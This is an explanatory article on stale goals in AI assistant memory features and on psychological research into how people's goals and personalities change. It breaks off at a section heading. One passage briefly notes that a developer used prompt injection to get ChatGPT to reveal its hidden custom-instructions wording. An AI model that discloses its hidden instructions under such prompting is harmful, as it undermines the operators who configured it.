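# Out-of-date goals in AI assistant memory and how to handle them

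## How assistants store goals and how the goals go out of date

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini keep notes about their users and draw on them in later conversations. Many of the notes are plain facts, like a job or a home town. Some record a person's long-term goals, such as finishing a degree or drinking less. A *stored goal* is a note that records such a goal, and each one is an *entry* in the assistant's memory.

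Stored goals spare people from explaining themselves every time, and they let an assistant hold users to plans they made when they were more determined. But people reach their goals, drop them, fall ill or have children, and the stored notes don't change. An assistant that keeps applying an old note gives advice that fits the user's earlier situation, while one that discards old notes too readily loses what the user asked it to keep. The right balance depends partly on psychology, meaning how long goals last and how well people foresee when they will end, and partly on how the software works.

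### How a note reaches the model

The language model that writes an assistant's replies carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Separate memory software stores short statements about the user and, when a new conversation opens, copies some or all of them into the text that the model receives before the user's own words. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for the misuse of these statements, describes the process in symbols. The store is a set of sentences *M* = {*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ}, the user types a query *q*, and the model generates its reply from the prompt *p* = [*M* ‖ *q*], where the bars mean that *q* directly follows *M*. According to the paper, many products use the simplest arrangement, in which all of *M* goes into every prompt. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes largely from people who got assistants to reveal their hidden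 instructions.

A stored goal is one more sentence for the model to read. "User is saving for a house deposit" reads the same after two weeks as after four years, unless somebody wrote a date into it.

An assistant with a larger store has to choose what to copy into the model's input. Gemini 3 can take in about a million tokens (words and pieces of words) at once, but one person's email and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude, according to the Google paper *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026). Google calls picking out the useful parts "context packing". This selection relies on relevance to the question, which is a poor guide to how old the information is. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. When that user asks for a commuting plan, a system that searches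 by similarity of meaning may retrieve the note about cycling and miss the one about the leg.

### Instructions, saved memories and summaries in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has acquired the three usual forms of memory one after another, and all three are still in use.

*Custom instructions* are text that the user writes in the settings. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, they apply to every chat at once, can run to 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others, and change when the user edits them. Developer Simon Willison's *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* reports the wording that introduced them to the model when the feature appeared in 2023. OpenAI told the model that the user's profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and that it should judge how closely each new request related to the profile. This again filters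 for relevance, so an ambition to become team leader that the user abandoned long ago would still pass whenever they asked about work.

ChatGPT's *saved memories*, introduced in April 2024, are single statements in a list. According to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*, ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, explains that the list is separate from the chats, so deleting a conversation does not delete a goal saved from it. Some plans include sorting and a version history for the list.

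OpenAI wrote that these entries "tend to go stale over time" and end up wrong or irrelevant. In an FAQ passage quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026), the company added that users had to manage updates to the list by hand, and that the list could hold "I'm training for a marathon" next to "I sprained my ankle".

*Automatic summaries* need no request from the user. OpenAI introduced them in April 2025 under the name "dreaming", a background process that reviews past chats and saves what seems useful. Willison described the result that year as in effect a dossier, which ChatGPT would bring to every future chat. A stronger version began to replace the saved list in June 2026, though some users can switch back. It rewrites entries as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. On OpenAI's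 own tests of whether answers stay right over time, accuracy rose from 52.2% for the 2025 system to 75.1% for the new version, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*.

The Singapore example and OpenAI's other example, a birthday party planned for next Saturday, are easy cases because their dates show when they are out of date. "Push me towards promotion" has no such date, and the background process can revise it only from what happens to appear in chats and connected apps.

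Users see a summary page where they can type corrections and, in some cases, select "Don't mention this again". OpenAI cautions that the page may omit details ChatGPT can still use, that the list of sources under a reply may be incomplete, and that selecting "Don't mention this again" does not remove the original source. A user who checks the page carefully could therefore still miss an old goal that affects the replies.

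### Claude and Gemini

Claude used to write one summary of a user's chats and refresh it every 24 hours, and it still does on some Enterprise accounts. Under the current system, it saves separate topics during the conversation, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Anthropic's announcement of the change, gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September. The user mentions the change once, and the next conversation starts from the new date. Users can open, edit or delete each topic.

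Anthropic says little else about outdated entries. When a user corrects a topic, such as a company's old name, the correction carries into every later conversation. But neither page mentions dates on topics or a routine for revisiting topics the user has stopped talking about. Topics also remain after the chats they came from are deleted, whereas under the old system, deleting a conversation removed it from the summary.

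Unless the user opts in, Claude does not store information about health, religious belief, politics and similar matters. This privacy rule is sensible, but it may leave out-of-date goals in memory. For example, Claude may store a user's goal of running a marathon but not the knee operation that ends it, because the operation is a health matter. Anthropic does not say whether Claude would still update the marathon topic without recording the reason.

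Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers both instructions that the user writes, which appear as "Saved info" in some regions, and a memory summary that eligible users can review and change. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as a sample instruction. A label under the reply usually shows when Gemini has used such an instruction. Gemini also picks up preferences from past chats through a setting that is on by default, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*. Google deletes the chat record after 18 months unless the user chooses another period.

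Users can also move entries between assistants. With the import tool in Google's *Make the switch*, a user asks another assistant to summarise her preferences and pastes the summary into Gemini. Unless the summary includes dates, a goal from 2023 looks as recent as everything else imported that day.

Like ChatGPT, Gemini can read connected apps. Google launched this feature, called Personal Intelligence, in January 2026 for Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. It gives Gemini evidence that the user never typed into a chat, but at the launch Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, warned that Gemini may struggle with timing and with relationship changes, "like divorces". Venkatachary listed "Missing major life changes" among the known problems, with divorce and a death in the family as examples, and described Gemini suggesting an anniversary dinner with a former partner.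 Corrections can also fail to take effect, as when a user tells Gemini that she doesn't usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

Neither author gives a rate, so these warnings don't show how often Gemini misses a divorce. They also concern a beta version that Google has since had most of a year to improve. Removing the evidence by hand is slow. Google's help page on connected apps says that Gemini may take days to reflect a deleted email, and that it may keep using information from a disconnected app if a past chat contains it.

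### When a stored goal is stale

A stored goal is *stale* if the assistant still applies it even though the user no longer holds it or circumstances have made it pointless. An outdated goal that stays in memory but never affects a reply is merely clutter, as is one that the software has already rewritten in the past tense.

An entry can be wrong even when it is new. Woodward imagines Gemini inferring that a parent loves golf from hundreds of photos of them at a golf course, when the parent is there only because their son plays. In one of Venkatachary's cases, an assistant infers from a receipt for concert tickets that the user likes heavy metal, but the tickets were a present for their brother. Both inferences were wrong from the start, so a remedy based on age, such as trusting older entries less, would not reduce trust in them while they are new.

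A user may also make a *momentary request*, which conflicts with a stored goal but applies only to the present conversation. For example, a vegetarian may ask for a roast chicken recipe because her father is coming to dinner. The assistant should follow the entry about her diet again the next day. If it instead concludes that she has given up vegetarianism, it will replace a correct entry with a wrong one, and the error will be hard to spot later because recent evidence appears to support the change.

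An assistant can also apply a current goal where it isn't relevant. Venkatachary's list includes a user who asks what socks to buy and is offered only running socks by Gemini because she has a marathon coming up. Pulipaka and colleagues call the general problem cross-domain leakage. They tested 18 models on questions designed to provoke it and found a median failure rate of 53%. To the user, this can look the same as an out-of-date goal, since an unwanted memory appears in the reply in both cases, but deleting the marathon entry would be the wrong fix because the goal is still current.

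### How goals end, and why the assistant may not hear of it

The simplest way for a goal to end is success. For example, a user finishes saving for a deposit and stops asking about savings accounts. A goal can also end because its date passes, as with a race in October, whether or not the user ran it. This is the only ending an assistant can detect from the date alone. A user may also give up a goal, often gradually and without deciding to on any particular day. Another goal may replace it, as when someone who wanted a promotion now wants shorter hours or a different profession. Finally, circumstances can make a goal pointless even though the user would still, in some sense, like to achieve it. An employer might, for instance, close the department where the user expected to be promoted.

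These endings overlap. If an injury makes a runner miss the October race, the goal's date has passed and the runner's circumstances have changed. Some goals lack one of these endings, since nobody completes "eat vegetarian", for example. Other goals only pause. In Chao and colleagues' example, a broken leg rules out cycling for a while, and an assistant that permanently deleted the cycling entry might well be missing a current goal by spring.

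An assistant may not learn about any of this. Chao and colleagues treat the user's situation as a hidden state, a set of attributes such as health, location and routine that shift over time, and each message as partial and noisy evidence about a few of them. People message an assistant about things they want help with. A user who loses interest in a promotion needs no help with that, so no message records it. When a change does come up, the user often mentions it only indirectly. For example, a user on record as living in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland but never says that she has moved. This is an *implicit conflict*, a later remark that implies an earlier entry is no longer true.

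Some product features also keep news out of an assistant's memory. ChatGPT's temporary chats do not update its memory, according to OpenAI, and neither do Claude's incognito chats. Anthropic says that Claude also adds nothing to memory from conversations held while the user has it paused, and that it keeps a separate memory for each project. If a user mentions going part-time inside a project on the household budget, Claude might never update a career goal stored outside that project. Someone who uses two assistants may have shared the news only with the other one.

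### One user, four entries

Suppose a user named Judith asks her assistant in January 2026 to save four goals: "run a marathon in October 2026", "push me towards promotion", "save for a house deposit" and "eat vegetarian". In August she has a child, though she may not have known in January that she was pregnant. She never edits the goals, and in December she asks for a weekly plan. In the simplest design, the model receives her four goals from January, followed by that request.

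| Entry | If it is stale and the assistant applies it | If it still holds and the assistant ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Run a marathon in October 2026 | Long runs for a race that is over, at a training load meant for someone who had not given birth four months earlier | She has her eye on a spring race instead and loses weeks of preparation |
| Push me towards promotion | Extra projects and evening courses for someone who is on leave or wants shorter hours, with pressure she now resents | Her career drops out of the plan because she had a baby |
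| Save for a house deposit | A plan that avoids paid childcare for the sake of a house she no longer wants | The money goes elsewhere and the purchase slips, perhaps by years |
| Eat vegetarian | Meals and a shopping list she doesn't want | Meat in the plan, which is a nuisance or, if her reasons are moral or religious, something worse |

The marathon entry cannot still be literally true in December, but Judith may still want to run a marathon. The assistant cannot tell from the calendar whether she ran, dropped the idea or put it off until after the birth.

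She would notice some of these errors much sooner than others. If Monday's menu includes meat, she will see it immediately and can correct it in a sentence. But a plan that leaves no time for the promotion looks like any other full week, so she may not realise for months that the assistant has stopped helping her work towards it.

If the assistant does know about the baby, it has strong evidence about what Judith's week looks like but much weaker evidence about what she wants from her job. Some new parents want less work and others want a higher salary more than before, so an assistant that drops the promotion goal because of the birth alone is guessing from a stereotype. The house may have become more urgent, or childcare costs may have used up the deposit. The birth gives no particular reason to doubt the diet goal, and eleven months without mentioning it is about what one would expect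 if she is still vegetarian and the assistant keeps suggesting suitable recipes.

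## Why people expect their present goals to last

Of the four goals that Judith saved in January, only the marathon had a date. She didn't say how long she expected to want the other three, but there is some reason to think she would have overestimated. The *end-of-history illusion* is people's reported tendency to expect that they will change less in the future than they have in the past, or than they actually will. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) named it in *The End of History Illusion*, based on evidence from more than 19,000 people. Their methods drew criticism within days, much of it sound, and psychologists still disagree about how large the illusion is.

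### Looking ten years ahead and ten years back

To avoid waiting ten years to check people's predictions, Quoidbach's team asked some adults (predictors) how much they would change over the next ten years and others (reporters) how much they had changed over the past ten. They then compared predictors of each age with reporters ten years older. A 30-year-old's prediction and a 40-year-old's memory both cover the decade between 30 and 40, so the two groups should describe similar amounts of change if people predict it accurately.

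For the personality study, the team recruited 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television programme about happiness. About 80% were women. Everyone filled in a short questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience). Reporters then filled it in as they would have done ten years earlier, and predictors as they expected to ten years later. The researchers averaged the size of the differences across the five traits, ignoring whether each was a rise or a fall. Predictors expected less change than reporters ten years older remembered. Older people remembered or expected less change than younger people, but the gap between the two groups did not shrink with age.

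In a study of values, 2,717 adults rated how much ten ideals, such as success, security and pleasure, mattered to them. The gap between the change some people predicted and the change others remembered was wider in this study. It narrowed with age but was still present among the over-50s. Another 7,130 adults named their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday. Some reported whether each had been different ten years before, and others predicted whether each would be different in ten years. Again, the predictors expected fewer changes than the reporters remembered.

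The last study measured the error in dollars. Some of its 170 participants named their current favourite band and said how much they would pay today to see it perform in ten years. Others named their favourite band from ten years ago and said how much they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group offered $129 on average, 61% more than the second group's $80. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people overpay for future chances to indulge their present tastes.

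"The End of History Illusion" suggests two causes but tests neither. One is that people tend to think well of their own personalities, values and tastes, and like to believe that they know themselves, so they dislike the idea of changing. The other possible cause is that imagining a future self is harder than remembering a past one, so people who struggle to picture a change may conclude that it is unlikely.

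### Whether the reporters remembered correctly

When people predict less change than they remember, they may be underestimating future change or overestimating past change. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers had no data of their own on how much people actually changed. He also thought the concert comparison was unfair, because people know things about a band they loved ten years ago that they can't yet know about a current favourite, such as whether its later albums were any good. They may also have seen the older favourite several times already.

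To check that the two groups were not reading words like "conscientious" differently, Quoidbach's team had 613 more adults both report their past change and predict their future change, and the gap remained. This check couldn't show whether people remembered their past personalities accurately, so the team also used MIDUS, a long-running American survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults in 1995–96 and again in 2004–06. They compared the samples by intraclass correlation, a measure of how closely two sets of scores agree, where 1 means the scores are identical and lower figures mean more change. The correlation was 0.52 between the two MIDUS measurements, 0.51 between present and remembered personality in the French sample, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. On these figures, the reporters had the amount of change about right and the predictors expected too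 little.

The check is ingenious but rough, because it compares French website visitors with an American survey sample that answered a different questionnaire. Another defence of the preference study is that people should remember who their best friend was. Jarrett noted that the team cited no data on this point either, and memory for less concrete preferences can be poor. In *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*, which followed people for 13 years, participants came to care more about a partner's status and resources but believed they had come to care less.

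### When "no change" is the best guess

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more damaging objection, which would hold even if everybody's memory were perfect. A psychologist's blog post, *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), explains it with an example. Someone scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to move by about 15 points over ten years, but has no idea in which direction. Their score could end up around 35 or 65, so their best single prediction is the average, 50. The researchers would record this person as expecting no change, even though they expect to move by about 15 points.

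Let *c* be a person's present score and *P* the uncertain future one. A sensible predictor gives the expected value E(*P*), so the researchers calculate a predicted change of |E(*P*) − *c*|. Reporters have already lived through one of the possible outcomes, so their reported changes average E|*P* − *c*|. This average is never smaller than the predicted change, and it is larger whenever the score could either rise or fall. The two groups would therefore still show a gap even if the predictors had accurate expectations and the reporters had perfect memories.

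A postscript on the website Big Think pointed out that the preference questions have a form of the same problem. Suppose a woman thinks each of her five favourites has a 30% chance of changing. The right answer to every question is "the same", even though she expects one or two of the five to change.

According to the supplement to the 2013 paper, participants answered the preference questions on a four-point scale, from certainly the same to certainly different, which let them express doubt. The researchers later reduced the answers to "same" and "different". The standardised effect, where 0 would mean no gap between predictors and reporters, was −0.06 on the original scale and −0.19 after this change. So most of the effect disappeared when the analysis kept people's uncertainty, as one would expect from Ellenberg's argument, though what remained was still statistically significant. Readers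 who reanalysed the team's data also found, according to the blog post, that the illusion largely went away in the data sets that allowed the test.

The best reply to this objection is a study in Quoidbach and colleagues' 2013 paper, which they had already run for a similar reason. They asked 1,163 adults how much they had "changed as a person over the last 10 years" or would change over the next ten. Nobody had to name a direction, so rises and falls could not cancel out, and predictors still expected less change than people ten years older recalled. The result isn't conclusive, since some people may answer by picturing a single future self and comparing it with the present one, in which case possible rises and falls could still cancel out. The study also relies on memory, and no survey has measured how much people change "as a person".

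### Absolute and directional change in life satisfaction

Studies that follow the same people over time don't depend on memory. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used data from 2,390 MIDUS participants who had answered in three waves about nine years apart. In the second wave, when their average age was 55, they rated their current lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their ratings in ten years. The third wave showed how much their ratings had actually changed. Ignoring the direction of change, 36% had expected less change than occurred, 38% were accurate and 26% had expected more. Harris and Busseri concluded that the illusion did not describe most people.

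Quoidbach's team reanalysed the survey and came to the opposite conclusion. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020) argues that Harris and Busseri studied *mean-level change*, the rise or fall of the group's average, and missed changes in individuals, just as the average height of a skyscraper's elevators hardly varies while each one moves. On a measure of individual stability, predictions scored 0.61 and actual experience 0.47, so people's lives had changed more than they expected. People from their early 40s to their early 70s underestimated change. Those over 75 seemed to overestimate it, although there were few of them.

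In their reply, Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, located the disagreement elsewhere. *Directional change* is the later score minus the earlier one, with its plus or minus sign. *Absolute change* is the same difference without the sign. If one person's satisfaction rises by two points and another's falls by two, the average directional change is zero and the average absolute change is two. The same 2,390 people look quite different on the two measures:

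| Average change over the following decade | Expected | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Directional | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Absolute | 0.82 | 0.97 |

People expected their lives to improve, and on average their lives did not, so they overestimated the net change. But they underestimated how much their lives would change regardless of direction. People in their 30s to 50s expected too much improvement, and those in their 70s expected too much decline.

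Both teams' arithmetic is correct. More people expected too little change (36%) than too much (26%), which is enough to pull the average prediction below the actual change even though 64% of people did not underestimate it. Absolute change is the more useful measure for a stored goal, because Judith's promotion entry goes out of date whether she comes to want shorter hours or decides to start her own company. Direction matters when an assistant tries to guess what has replaced the old goal.

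However, Ellenberg's objection still applies to a longitudinal design. Someone who thinks her satisfaction might go up or down by a point will predict no change, and her satisfaction will then change by a point. The gap between 0.82 and 0.97 could come partly from people who understood their prospects accurately.

### Declines that people did not foresee

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating students for the four months around graduation. Participants rated their personality and values at the start and predicted their later ratings. At the end they rated themselves again and recalled their earlier answers. The graduating students also took two general-knowledge quizzes, which provided a measure that did not depend on self-description.

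Across all the measures, people expected less absolute change than they went on to show, by 0.72 standard deviations (*d* = −0.72), a difference psychologists would call fairly large. People also remembered less change than had occurred (*d* = −0.51). The gap between predicted and remembered change, the only one the 2013 studies could measure directly, was much smaller (*d* = −0.18).

Most of the shortfall came from people whose scores fell. On the 100-point personality scale in the one-year study, students who declined dropped by an average of 12.25 points after predicting a gain of 3.62. Those who improved gained 13.07 points after predicting 7.73. About half of the students declined over the year. Fewer had predicted a decline, and those who did expected a smaller drop than the decliners had. The students seem to have expected mainly the changes they would welcome, rather than to have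 thought they had finished changing.

### How much of the change is random error

People who answer the same question twice rarely give identical answers, even when nothing about them has changed. They may be in a better mood the second time, or hesitate between a 7 and an 8 both times and choose differently. Each rating is the person's true level plus some error, so the difference between two ratings contains two errors. These errors mostly cancel out in a group's average directional change, but not in absolute change, because an accidental rise and an accidental fall both count as change.

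Random error inflates predicted change less than measured change, because people give their present and predicted ratings in the same sitting and a good mood probably lifts both. Measured change will therefore tend to exceed predicted change even if people foresee their futures accurately. It would also tend to exceed remembered change, which people also rate in one sitting. Molouki and colleagues did find that both remembered and predicted change fell short of measured change.

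Data from Molouki and colleagues allow a more direct test of whether random error explains the effect. The graduating students rated their personalities on a five-item scale and a ten-item one. When a separate group took each scale twice, two weeks apart, their answers correlated at 0.795 on the short scale and 0.923 on the longer one, so the short scale had much more random error. The students underestimated absolute change on the short scale but not on the longer one, even though both covered the same people over the same four months. Molouki and colleagues said that the discrepancy needed more investigation. This is only one comparison over a short period, but it is the result one would expect if error accounted for much of the effect.

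Measurement error could also explain the life-satisfaction result. If errors in the present and predicted ratings cancel, error amounting to about a seventh of the variance would create the whole gap between 0.82 and 0.97. This is a rough estimate from the spread of Harris and Busseri's ratings and the correlation between waves. It corresponds to a short-term retest correlation of about 0.86, and a single question could easily have a lower one.

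The same reasoning applies to the 0.52 that Quoidbach and colleagues took from MIDUS as their measure of real personality change. A standard correction divides an observed correlation by the scale's reliability. If the MIDUS scale had a reliability of 0.80, the corrected figure would be 0.65, the same as for the predictions. The reporters, at 0.51, would then be the ones in error, as Jarrett suspected. The scale's true reliability may be higher, and the French ratings also contain errors, so this shows only that the conclusion could easily reverse.

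The finding of over-optimism is more reliable, because random errors largely cancel out in an average. On average, students in the one-year study expected to gain nearly six points on the personality scale but gained less than half a point. The division into improvers and decliners is less reliable, because some of the students who "declined" had probably just rated themselves too high the first time.

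### Other countries, children and other people

Most of this evidence comes from Europe and the United States. In *Understanding Personality and Dynamic Life Stories Through a Cultural Lens*, Haas and Omura asked 794 Japanese and 815 Americans about themselves at present, ten years earlier and ten years ahead. *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) reports that they also analysed existing answers from about 5,000 middle-aged people in the two countries. People in both countries reported more past change in life satisfaction, family relationships and work than they expected in the future, and the gap was larger among Americans.

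But the gap between remembered and predicted change can widen either because people remember more change or because they predict less. The Americans tended to judge their past selves harshly, especially if they had high self-esteem, while the Japanese remembered theirs as similar to their present selves or better. Much of the national difference may therefore lie in how people describe their past. However, people who felt that they knew themselves well, more of whom were American, also predicted less personality change. That fits the suggestion by Quoidbach's team that people resist the idea of change because it threatens their self-knowledge. Haas and Omura had no data on how participants later changed, so they could not say which country's predictions were better.

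The asymmetry appears in childhood. In *Forever young* (2024), 256 children aged 4 to 11 tended to accept that they had been different in the past but not that they would be different in the future. Another 83 children who were asked about other people did not show this pattern.

Adults do misjudge which of other people's characteristics are most stable. For *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. They compared the answers for 24 of these with survey data on 166,971 people in four countries. Participants rated the Big Five personality traits among the most stable characteristics, but these change about as much as many others. Extraversion, which they rated the most stable, falls by about 0.8 standard deviations over the lifespan. Participants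 tended to overestimate how much life satisfaction and similar qualities change relative to the other characteristics.

These are average changes across whole populations, so random error can't have inflated them the way it inflates absolute change in individuals. Correcting for unreliable scales made the estimated changes somewhat larger but didn't change the conclusions. However, participants were judging people in general, and only how much one characteristic changes compared with another. The study suggests that the error depends on which characteristic people are asked about. It doesn't support the idea that people underestimate every kind of change, and it didn't ask about personal goals.

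### Projection bias

Economists call a related error about wants *projection bias*. People tend to overestimate how much their present preferences will persist, as Molouki and colleagues summarise the work of George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. For example, a hungry shopper may buy too much food for the week, even though he won't be hungry for most of it.

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin set it out as a formula in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). Let *u*(*c*, *s*) be the satisfaction a person gets from *c* when in state *s*. Someone who is now in state *s*′ and will later be in state *s* predicts

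(1 − *α*) *u*(*c*, *s*) + *α* *u*(*c*, *s*′)

where *α* lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the prediction is accurate, and at 1 the person assumes that she will feel exactly as she does today. Suppose a promotion is worth 10 to Judith in January and will be worth 4 to her once she has a child. With *α* at one half she predicts 7. She sees that she will care less but not how much less.

Ellenberg's objection doesn't apply to this model. His predictor doesn't know what is coming, so he sensibly picks the middle of the range. Judith, in this example, knows what her situation will be and still mispredicts her reaction to it. If the model is right, when a user states a goal also matters. "Push me towards promotion", saved on the evening after a glowing appraisal, would reflect that evening's mood more than she realises.

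### What "permanent" tells an assistant

When a user says that a goal is permanent, she tells the assistant that she holds it firmly now and wants it kept. Her statement is weak evidence of how long she will hold it, whichever side is right about the illusion. If Quoidbach's team are right, her forecast is biased towards the present. If Ellenberg is right, her forecast may be good, but "I'll still want this" only means that she is more likely to keep the goal than drop it. If Judith had given each of her four goals a 75% chance of lasting the year, she would have been correct to answer "yes" to every one while expecting to lose one of them.

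Applying this evidence to stored goals requires an inference, because the studies measured traits, values, tastes and life satisfaction, and goals may behave differently. A person can achieve a goal and be finished with it, which isn't true of a personality trait, and people sometimes commit themselves to a goal by spending money on it or telling their friends. Finding out how fast goals change would require measuring them directly.

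The step is safer for some entries than for others. If someone has eaten no meat for twenty years and calls her diet permanent, her track record deserves more weight than her forecast, whereas someone who took up running last week has only a forecast. The students' over-optimism also suggests caution about self-improvement goals, since people who expect to become steadily more disciplined will tend to underestimate the chance that they give up. Asking "Will you always want this?" a second time does little to improve an assistant's estimate. Asking what the user wants today has its own biases, but it doesn't require her to predict anything.

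## How fast goals change, and around which life events

Someone who asks an assistant to push her towards promotion may also want a successful career in general and have promised herself to apply for one senior post before the summer. She could drop any one of these goals and keep the other two.

A *life goal* is a broad aim, such as raising a family, becoming wealthy or living by a faith, that shapes a person's choices for years or decades. A *personal project* is a specific undertaking that lasts months or years, such as training for a marathon or working towards a promotion. A *resolution* is a promise to start behaving differently, often from 1 January. The boundaries between these categories are not strict. In *Effects of Goal Appraisals and Goal Motivation on Dimensions of Identity Development* (2021), Mulvihill, Hortop and colleagues asked American high-school students about their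 personal projects, with examples ranging from buying a friend a birthday present to finishing a four-year degree.

The longest studies follow life goals, which limits their use for understanding stored goals like Judith's. Her marathon and promotion are projects, and her house deposit arguably is too.

### Life goals from 18 to 40

*Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals* (Atherton et al., 2020) uses a survey of students who entered the University of California, Berkeley, in 1992. The students rated the importance of about two dozen goals from 1 to 5, six times during college and once more at about age 40. The last round included 251 of the original 508 students. The researchers sorted the goals into seven kinds and calculated the *rank-order stability* of each, which is the correlation between people's scores at two times. It is 1 if people keep the same order relative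 to one another, and 0 if the earlier order doesn't help predict the later one.

| Kind of goal | Stability, 18 to 22 | Stability, 22 to 40 | Stability, 18 to 40 | Change in average importance, 18 to 40 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.63 | −0.19 |
| Family and relationships | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.13 |
| Artistic | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 | −0.38 |
| Political | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | −0.40 |
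| Helping others | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.08 |
| Fun and new experiences | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.41 | −0.14 |
| Economic | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

The correlations already allow for random error in the ratings. Economic goals, such as wealth and a high-status career, were the least stable over the whole period, although they had been quite stable during college.

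People's goals changed faster in college than afterwards. The correlation between earlier and later goals was 0.63 over the four years of college. At that rate of change, it would have been about 0.1 over the 18 years after college, but it was 0.55. Some people also seem to have gone back to goals they had moved away from. If the changes after college were unrelated to the changes during it, the correlation over the whole period would be the product of the two, or 0.35, but it was 0.49. The gap was widest for political goals, with an expected correlation of 0.25 and a measured one of 0.46. Presumably some of those who lost interest in public affairs at college had regained it by 40. An assistant that deleted a life goal because the user hadn't mentioned it for a few years might be deleting one the user would want again.

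The average importance of all seven kinds of goal fell slightly. Atherton and colleagues suggest that by 40 people had achieved some goals, run out of time for others, or come to know themselves better. They also report that the importance of fun fell for 100% of the sample, of family for 97% and of religion for 63%. These percentages come from a smoothed trend that the researchers' model fitted to each person, not from counting people whose ratings fell, and for fun the model found almost no variation between people's trends. If the scores follow a bell curve, then with a stability of 0.41 and an average drop of 0.14 standard deviations, only about 55% of people would be expected to rate fun lower at 40 than at 18. An earlier analysis of the same students during college, *Goal and Personality Trait Development in Emerging Adulthood* (Roberts, O'Donnell and Robins, 2004), also found marked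 differences in how individuals' goals changed.

The Berkeley graduates are not a typical sample, since their median salary at 40 was $97,000 and half of the original group had dropped out of the study. But results elsewhere are similar. In a German survey of 3,553 people aged 16 and over, listed in the World Database of Happiness, the correlation between 1995 and 2004 was 0.49 for both success and family goals and 0.41 for altruistic goals. Andreea Sutu, Rodica Damian and colleagues followed two representative samples of Icelandic adolescents, of 485 and 1,339 people, for 12 years. They found relatively high rank-order stability, according to Neuroscience News' *From Teen Dreams to Adult Achievements*. Most goals became less important as the Icelanders grew up, but family and community goals did not.

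### Why a correlation of 0.5 does not mean that half the goals survive

The correlation between people's ratings of a goal at two ages doesn't show how much the goal's importance to them has changed. Suppose three students rate wealth at 5, 4 and 3 when they are 18, and at 3, 2 and 1 when they are 40. The correlation is a perfect 1 because they have kept their order, even though each rating has fallen by two points. If everyone in a large group instead rates family at 4 or 5 both times, with chance deciding which, the correlation is about 0 even though everyone still wants a family.

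To convert a correlation into a survival rate, we have to decide how much someone must care about a goal to count as having it. If the correlation is 0.49, scores follow a bell curve and the average doesn't change, about 66% of the people in the top half at 18 would still be in the top half at 40. If only the top quarter count as having the goal, about 48% would still be in the top quarter. By chance alone, these figures would be 50% and 25%. The survival rate therefore depends heavily on the cut-off, and neither cut-off is more correct.

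A goal's importance also differs from the effort someone puts into it. Atherton and colleagues point out that a person can consider any number of goals important, but spending time on one leaves less for the others. Judith could rate her career at 5 in both January and December and still want no extra work this winter. To plan her week, the assistant needs to know how much effort she wants to put into each goal, which these ratings don't measure.

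### Counting the goals that people name

Another method is to ask people about their goals, then ask again years later. *Similarities and Differences in the Trajectories of Young Adults' Major Developmental Goals* (Yau, 2020) used a survey of students at four Los Angeles high schools. The students listed up to three goals for the next ten years just before they graduated and again four years later. Coders sorted the answers into categories, and 461 students had usable answers both times.

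| Category | Named it at the end of high school | Of these, named it again four years later | Of the other students, named it four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 335 | 70% | 48% |
| Career | 350 | 70% | 58% |
| Relationships | 189 | 60% | 47% |
| Financial | 118 | 50% | 47% |

Half of the students with a financial goal named one again four years later, but 47% of the students without one had acquired one by then (last column). Knowing that a school-leaver wanted money or a car therefore barely helped to predict whether they would want such things four years later. An earlier education goal was a much better predictor of a later one.

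The number of students with a relationship goal rose from 189 to 241, because 127 students took one up and 75 dropped one.

The percentages could be too high or too low as measures of how long a goal lasts. A student who wanted to be a doctor at 18 and a lawyer at 22 counts as having kept a career goal, although an assistant's memory of "help me get into medical school" would be badly out of date. Students could also give only three answers, so they might have left out goals they still held. Fewer than half of the 1,183 students who began the survey gave enough answers to be included in the analysis, and those who did were more likely to be white, female and the children of graduates.

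### Personal projects

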